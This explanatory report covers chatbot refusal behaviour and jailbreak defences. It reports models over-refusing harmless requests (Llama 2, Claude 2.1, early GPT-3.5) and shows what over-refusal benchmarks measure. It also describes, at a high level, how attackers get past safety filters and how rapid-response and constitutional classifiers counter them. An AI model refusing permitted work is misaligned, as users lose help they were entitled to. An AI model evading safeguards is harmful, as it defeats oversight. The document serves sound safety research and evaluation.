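Jailbreaks worsen the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If a jailbreak lowers the average score of harmful requests from 60 to 40, the same as that of harmless ones, no threshold can separate the two. To refuse 84% of the jailbreaks, the chatbot would have to refuse 84% of harmless requests. Training it to treat the jailbreak's wording as suspicious works better, but it then treats harmless requests in that wording as suspicious too, which would explain why one later version refused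 to work out 1 + 1 after a jailbreak prompt.

### Complaints about refusals and politics

Many of the public complaints in early 2023 were about unequal treatment. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, give an example in which ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women, saying that derogatory jokes about any group were inappropriate, but told one about men. They also recreated 21 prompts from a New York Post article that accused ChatGPT of bias, and found most of the alleged biases in ChatGPT's replies. The newspaper presumably picked its examples to make a case, so this doesn't show how common such biases were.

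This sort of complaint is about uneven scoring more than strictness. The word "women" added more points to the suspicion score than the word "men" did. OpenAI could have moved the threshold far enough that ChatGPT would joke about both men and women, or about neither, but the uneven scoring would still have affected some other request.

In its February 2023 post on how AI systems should behave, OpenAI replied that many of the concerns about political or offensive outputs were valid and had uncovered real limitations. It published part of the guidelines it gave its reviewers, which told them not to favour any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It promised reviewers clearer instructions on bias and on controversial figures and themes. Agarwal was blunter two weeks later, telling Heaven that "we know the model is still very biased".

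In the same post, after admitting that ChatGPT sometimes refused wrongly and sometimes failed to refuse, OpenAI wrote, "We believe that improvement in both respects is possible." OpenAI was claiming that the model could get better at telling which requests to refuse. The claim was reasonable for future models, but OpenAI offered no measurements, and the only change to refusals it had announced by then was a reduction, on 15 December.

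OpenAI also planned to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour within limits set by society, so different people would have different thresholds. It worried that without such limits, some people would use ChatGPT maliciously and others would get a chatbot that mindlessly reinforced their existing beliefs. It also thought that making every decision itself would concentrate too much power. Agarwal raised a related difficulty, telling Heaven that a search engine and a playful chatbot need quite different behaviour from the same kind of model.

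### What ChatGPT refused in one early test

Reuter and Schulze tested ChatGPT more extensively than the newspaper, sending it 1,706 prompts and labelling each reply by hand. They probably tested the March snapshot, because they used ChatGPT's API, which opened in March 2023, and published in June.

Their largest source was a collection of users' questions published by Quora, a question-and-answer site. The questions were sorted into sincere ones and insincere ones, meaning those asked to shock, offend or state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. One of the sincere questions it refused was how destructive a bomb would be if it contained all the world's uranium. ChatGPT said it could not provide information that might be used for harm, and urged the user to promote peace. Nobody could build such a bomb, and an estimate of its power would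 not help anyone build a smaller one.

The 7% that ChatGPT refused is probably the best available estimate of how often people with ordinary questions were refused that spring, but it is rough. Sincere questions can be harmful, and Reuter and Schulze didn't expect ChatGPT to answer all of them. Quora users may also ask different questions than ChatGPT users do.

They also found that refusals varied in degree. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question. In 61 it disputed an assumption in the question, in 21 it disclaimed its answer before giving it, and in 3 it lectured the user. Disputing a false premise is often the most helpful reply, so counting it as a refusal makes ChatGPT look a little less helpful than it was.

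The researchers then trained a model to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. A simpler version, which used only words and short phrases, linked refusals to controversial names such as Trump, plural group names such as "muslims" or "men", and insults such as "stupid". This fits the idea that ChatGPT reacted to surface wording, but Reuter and Schulze point out that controversial people may attract more questions that deserve a refusal.

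The best predictor was right 76% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. About 40% of the Quora questions were sincere, so someone who always guessed that ChatGPT would comply would have been right about

0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.53 ≈ 69%

of the time. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because ChatGPT could answer a question on one attempt and refuse it on the next.

### Why a lower answer rate can be good news

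When Chen and colleagues asked their 100 sensitive questions without a jailbreak, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 21% in March 2023 to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. The models were not supposed to answer any of these questions directly, so every refusal was correct and GPT-4's fall means it gave fewer unsafe answers. A test made up only of such questions can't detect over-refusal. GPT-3.5's six-point rise is a small loss of safety, but with 100 questions it is barely larger than chance would produce.

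GPT-4's refusals became less helpful. In March it typically wrote a paragraph explaining why it would not answer, but in June it said only that it was sorry and could not assist. Its average reply to these questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. A user who had worded a reasonable question badly no longer learned what was wrong with it.

The same study has a better possible example of over-refusal. Chen and colleagues also asked each version 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, and the share GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in the March version to 22.1% in the June version. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version answered that it would decline, while the June version responded that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost all the questions.

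Whether that counts as over-refusal depends on what one wants from a chatbot. The questions were harmless, and the prompt included an instruction to pick an option. But OpenAI had instructed its reviewers to avoid taking positions on controversial topics, so GPT-4's behavior in June was arguably what the company had wanted all along. A chatbot that declines to take sides is also less likely to draw complaints about its politics.

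### Tests built to catch needless refusals

Measuring over-refusal directly requires requests that look harmful but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, written by hand, in ten types. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, as in killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, about a historical event, or for private details of a fictional character. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. These differ as little as possible from the safe ones, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a computer process.

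GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and partly refused another 2%. It refused all but one of the unsafe ones. Of its 16 full refusals of safe questions, 13 concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Llama 2, Meta's open model from July 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When a user asked how to kill someone in a video game, it said it would not give advice on harming people "whether in a video game or in real life".

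Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to models giving too much weight to particular words. They also found that the instructions a developer places before the conversation greatly affected how often models refused. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original instructions and 14% without them. Meta dropped those instructions after this and other criticism. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost no questions, safe or unsafe, without safety instructions, but fully refused 9.6% of the safe ones when the researchers added them.

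The researchers did not test GPT-3.5, the model most people were using in early 2023. For that, the best evidence is a much larger test by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*. They built it in three steps:

1. A lightly restricted open model wrote about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as deception, privacy and self-harm.
2. The same model rewrote each request into five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. One request for help breaking into a house became a plea from someone who had lost their keys.
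3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was really safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The researchers picked out about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had rejected, and kept about 600 harmful prompts as a check.

| OpenAI model | Harmless prompts refused, full set | Harmless prompts refused, hard set | Harmful prompts answered |
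|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 preview | – | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, first version | – | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | – | 13.0% | 14.0% |

The March 2023 snapshot refused too much. It turned away about a third of the harmless prompts in the full set, while the next version turned away almost none. Every prompt in the set was written to provoke a refusal, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users were refused. The researchers counted refusals on the full set by searching for stock phrases. This could have inflated the March figure if the model used such phrases and then answered the question, but when they had GPT-4 judge a sample of the March replies, the two methods agreed almost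 exactly.

### What relaxing GPT-3.5 cost

Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 came to refuse fewer safe prompts by answering more harmful ones. This is right over the whole period, but the two updates look very different.

Between March and June 2023, refusals of harmless prompts fell by 32 points on the full set, while answers to harmful prompts rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of that rise came from sexual requests, and the model answered fewer harmful requests about deception than before. Raising a threshold that starts out far too low has a similar effect in the example with suspicion scores, where moving it from 30 to 40 cuts wrongful refusals from 84% to 50% and increases harmful answers only from 0.1% to about 2%. OpenAI may also have improved the model's judgement, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

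The March version's caution inconvenienced users who asked borderline but innocent questions, yet it did little to stop jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks almost equally effective on the March and June snapshots.

After the next relaxation, GPT-3.5 answered far more harmful prompts. By January 2024, it refused only 1.5 points fewer prompts on the full set than in June, and 26 points fewer on the hard set, but it answered nearly 38% of the harmful prompts. The share it answered rose from 6.6% to 57.4% for hateful requests and from 3.5% to 48.8% for deception. If anything, the 26-point drop understates the change, because the January snapshot was one of the models whose refusals determined which prompts were in the hard set.

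Chu and colleagues found that that snapshot had also become much better at refusing popular human-written jailbreaks. OpenAI had therefore made the same version stricter about well-known jailbreak wording and looser about harmful requests in plain words. A single safety score for the version would not show both changes.

Cui and colleagues also tried telling the January snapshot to be both helpful and safe. Its refusal rate then rose by about 35 points on the harmful prompts and about 55 points on the hard harmless ones. That would put it at roughly 97% and 68%, close to the March 2023 snapshot's 95% and 57%. So ten months of updates had apparently not made GPT-3.5 much better at telling the two groups apart, and on this test the January version behaves much like the March one with a higher threshold for refusing.

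Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, answered none of the harmful prompts and refused 99.8% of the hard harmless ones. Mistral's largest model refused only 9.7% of the hard harmless prompts and answered 27.2% of the harmful ones. Most of the published jailbreak defences tested on GPT-3.5 and a Llama model also made them refuse more harmless prompts.

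GPT-4 is the main exception among OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo refused exactly as many hard harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 snapshot and answered less than a tenth as many harmful ones. It had an advantage as one of the three models that voted on which prompts were safe, but the January 2024 preview of GPT-4, which didn't vote, did almost as well. This is the best support in these tests for OpenAI's claim that a model could both refuse fewer harmless prompts and answer fewer harmful ones. However, the improvement came from a more capable model with more safety training, whereas GPT-3.5's own updates mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

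### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI first tried to escape the trade-off between safety and helpfulness by changing the training signal. In February 2023 it named rule-based rewards among the outside ideas it was building on. It applied the idea to GPT-4 using the classifier with a written rubric, and described its work on the method in a separate paper in 2024. Rewarding only refusals would make the model more likely to refuse every prompt, including safe ones. The classifier also rewarded proper answers to safe prompts, which should help the model refuse unsafe prompts without refusing safe ones.

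OpenAI next questioned whether refusing should be a yes-or-no decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise and the other began more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had trained to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second outright. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise by rewording the prompt. Many jailbreaks work the same way.

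OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, with what it calls safe completions. The training judges the reply and gives it two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a sensible alternative. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, the possible replies compare like this:

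| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview with a little too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A general account of commonly known methods | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A bare apology | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe reply and that a bare apology scores very low, so the best strategy is to give as much help as the rules allow. OpenAI now judges requests about wrongdoing by whether the reply would make the harm materially easier, rather than by whether the user is seeking instructions. This makes a broad overview of car theft acceptable, but the model should still decline if the user states a harmful intention, even when the information is general.

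Yuan and colleagues call the older yes-or-no rule appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch, but think newer models can handle more nuance. To compare that rule with safe completions, they took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and collected four replies to each from every model. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways. In both comparisons, the model trained with safe completions gave safer replies to dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), had less severe failures and was considerably more helpful.

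OpenAI produced these results itself from its own traffic, though the version with matched models is fairer than most experiments in this field. The helpfulness scores also cover only replies the graders considered safe.

With safe completions, someone still has to decide how much detail about car theft is too much, and the model can misjudge that in either direction. But the mistakes should usually be smaller, because a user whose innocent question looks suspicious gets a general answer instead of an apology, and a user who disguises a harmful question gets less than full instructions. Some researchers prefer to keep refusals and improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for adjusting a model while it writes. It aims to make the replies more explanatory and constructive without changing what the model refuses.

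The change also makes older measurements harder to use. XSTest counts a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, and OR-Bench counts indirect refusals along with direct ones. A model that had moved from bare apologies to useful redirection might therefore score no better on either. Cui and colleagues, who built OR-Bench, say refusal is not a simple yes-or-no matter and want finer measures.

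Their newest figures for OpenAI are for GPT-4o. The August 2024 version refused 13.0% of the hard harmless prompts, almost twice as many as the first version, and answered nearly as many harmful ones as the first version did. Since then OpenAI has mostly described its progress without giving figures. According to its release notes, it rewrote its guidelines on refusal style around safe completions in September 2025, and it later promised fewer dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant, but neither note includes refusal rates. The notes also report that OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week in June 2025. The company had meant to improve the length of the replies, but its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content.

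## Whether faster patching and separate filters stop new jailbreaks

The critics thought OpenAI's fixes fell short because training on examples always leaves other wordings open. But OpenAI was also slow, probably had few examples of each jailbreak, and was retraining a model that had to do many other things, so its fixes could have fallen short even if patching can work. Since 2024, researchers have built systems that patch faster, generate more examples and train a separate filter instead of the chatbot. Their results give some idea of how much each of OpenAI's limitations mattered.

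### Retraining a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the assumption that no chatbot will resist every jailbreak, and asked how quickly a company could block a new one. Their method leaves the chatbot as it is. A small classifier reads each prompt first, and only the classifier changes:

1. The company spots a jailbreak that worked.
2. Another language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, using the same strategy for different forbidden requests.
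3. The company trains the classifier on these variations and on an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. It resets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

The researchers tested this with six known jailbreak strategies on three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the classifier one successful example of each strategy. New prompts using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and prompts using altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The number of harmless prompts refused hardly rose.

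Much of the classifier's effectiveness came from training on variations of the example. When the researchers trained it on the single example repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variations. A company that adds a viral prompt to its training data nearly unchanged is closer to the first case, and nothing OpenAI published about early 2023 shows how many variations it used.

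Peng and colleagues also tried blocking jailbreaks with text patterns written by a language model. After one example, the patterns blocked the same strategies very well but did much worse on the altered versions. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness to rewording, but OpenAI never explained its safeguard, so the similarity only suggests that it worked the same way.

The experiment was easier for the defender than a real attack would be, in two ways. The researchers used a fixed set of altered versions, whereas a real attacker would keep trying until the retrained classifier let one through. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that quick fixes suit harms that build up over many answers but may be inadequate where one bad answer can do great damage.

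### How quickly a company can do it

In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic describes testing the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to break one of its systems. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is harder than the previous one because people wrote the later prompts. However, they were not trying to beat the new classifier, and some of the later prompts were probably refinements of earlier ones.

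The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. OpenAI's recorded updates to the free version of ChatGPT came two to four weeks apart.

Speed alone would have helped a great deal. In the earlier model, where users find ten jailbreaks a week and forty work at any time, cutting each one's life to three days would leave

10 × 3/7 ≈ 4

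which would be a large gain in safety without any convergence.

Anthropic also expects convergence. It predicted that its system would become more robust as it fixed jailbreaks, because a defence against one kind can also work against kinds it has never seen. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak, one that worked across the dangerous topics it was guarding, to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A new one every twenty days that lasted two to four days would fit that estimate. Anthropic made these forecasts while defending its decision to release a model, and it concedes in the same report that some attacks will probably get round such measures entirely.

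The fix increased the classifier's false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably lower it again.

### Filters built from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that those 16,000 prompts attacked. Anthropic writes a list of rules, called a constitution, for what a filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes examples of both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt, and the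 other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. In ChatGPT's early interface, by contrast, the filter's verdict arrived after the user had seen the reply.

Sharma and colleagues explain why they did not simply train the chatbot to resist attacks. In preliminary experiments, training it on successful attacks "did not reliably generalize well", for instance from ordinary text to computer code. Wei and colleagues had argued something similar about GPT-4. Co-author Jan Leike had been very optimistic about targeted adversarial training in March 2023, when he was at OpenAI.

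To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

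The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the chatbot without classifiers, or about 19 more in the sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests that included kinds of jailbreak left out of its training, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 86% against the same chatbot relying on its own refusals. This is the strongest evidence for moving the defence out of the chatbot, but no people tried to break the improved version in these tests.

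People did attack its successors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three redesigns at Anthropic. The first judges each reply together with the prompt that produced it, because attackers had learned to make replies that looked harmless on their own. The second screens everything with a lightweight classifier and sends whatever looks suspicious to a better one. The third replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing, which adds almost no computation.

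| System | Attempts by attackers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and reply judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

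A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 found against the older design got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. So the design had resisted jailbreaks at a 44% refusal rate but failed once Anthropic ran a version of it at a rate customers would accept.

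The last row looks like a clear win, but a single jailbreak is very little to go on. If the newest system were no better than the older design, attackers would have expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The evidence is stronger for the three redesigns together, which had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. That comparison is still loose, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way and did not protect the same chatbot each time. The cost saving is much more certain.

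Outside experts also broke the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. They found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, which the paid attackers did not. Attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it have usually got through so far.

Attackers who get past the filters may gain less than expected, because disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods for evading the filters to difficult but harmless science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The size of the drop varies a lot, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

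### How long experts need

The best evidence on how much effort jailbreaks take comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a member of the institute, put the time at 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for another tested about six months later. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025) describes the increase as roughly 40-fold, which matches those times.

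Every system the AI Security Institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The record on ChatGPT contains no comparable measurement. The institute's testers presumably got better with practice, which would shorten the times, so a rise from minutes to hours is evidence that developers can make new jailbreaks harder to find. That evidence comes from very few models, however, and the improvement doesn't hold everywhere. Davies reported that the institute needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Protection also varied substantially between developers, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

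Davies credited the gains to engineering effort. Scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), which supports Wei and colleagues' argument that making models bigger would not solve the problem. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This may be because much of the protection now comes from filters around the model, which someone running a downloaded copy can leave out.

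Seven hours is not much work for a determined group, and others can copy the resulting attack. But needing that long changes the balance that Williams-King and colleagues described. If an expert needs a working day to develop an attack and the company can retrain a classifier in an afternoon, the company has less work to do than the attacker, provided it learns of the attack.

### The newest models

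Companies now use these filters on their most capable models, mostly to block help with weapons and hacking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also has a two-tier system, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a more expensive one examines them. Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity to Fable 5, released in 2026. When they detect such a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*). A false alarm therefore lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't necessarily leave the user without one. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5, a later model, has a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that checks what the probe flags, much like the cheapest design in the table.

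The filters have brought back the old trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though only in one subject. Anthropic wrote that it set Fable 5's classifiers with a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It admits that this blocks many harmless requests and a large fraction of those it considers low-risk, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find.

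People still dispute whether the filters have been broken. According to SecurityWeek, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new scores 0 overall. Most of the DAN prompts' output would have scored low on this scale.

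Anthropic and OpenAI still pay people to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. OpenAI had already doubled its reward for universal jailbreaks, and in November it raised its rewards for ordinary software flaws, which can now reach $172,000 with bonuses (Help Net Security (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The security firm Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Prizes for jailbreaks are poor evidence of how hard they are to find, but they suggest that the companies offering them think jailbreaks are still possible.

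### What would have carried over to early 2023

Some of these methods would have worked for ChatGPT. Users posted their jailbreaks on Reddit, so OpenAI could find many of them without detection software, and most did little harm while OpenAI prepared a fix. Peng and colleagues set out these conditions for rapid response. OpenAI could also have trained a filter like its Moderation endpoint on jailbreaks, using GPT-3 to write variations as Redwood Research had done. A small filter trained on hundreds of versions of DAN would probably have blocked the next few versions within days, whereas one popular role-play prompt seems to have worked on the default GPT-3.5 for about eleven months.

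In February 2023 OpenAI was changing the free model to serve more users, and the cheap probes were not yet available. Filters that raised the model's running costs by a quarter would have been hard to justify just to prevent rude jokes.

The low refusal rates carry over least well to ChatGPT. Anthropic's filters cover a few subjects that hardly anyone brings up, so they can block many questions about those subjects without affecting most users. Even so, the retrained classifier blocked about a fifth of the harmless biology questions. In 2023, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse hate speech, fraud, sexual content and advice on crime, which overlap with novels, history lessons, jokes and the news. A filter that wrongly blocked the same share of harmless requests close to those subjects would have interrupted a far larger share of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers leave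 out fraud and scams that involve no malware.

Partial protection is also worth more against weapons than against most of what ChatGPT refused. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of them only

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

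of the time. Someone who wants a racist joke or a fraudulent email needs one success and can keep trying. Ten minutes, the time Davies gave for harmful content other than biological misuse, would still have been quick enough for most of ChatGPT's early jailbreakers.
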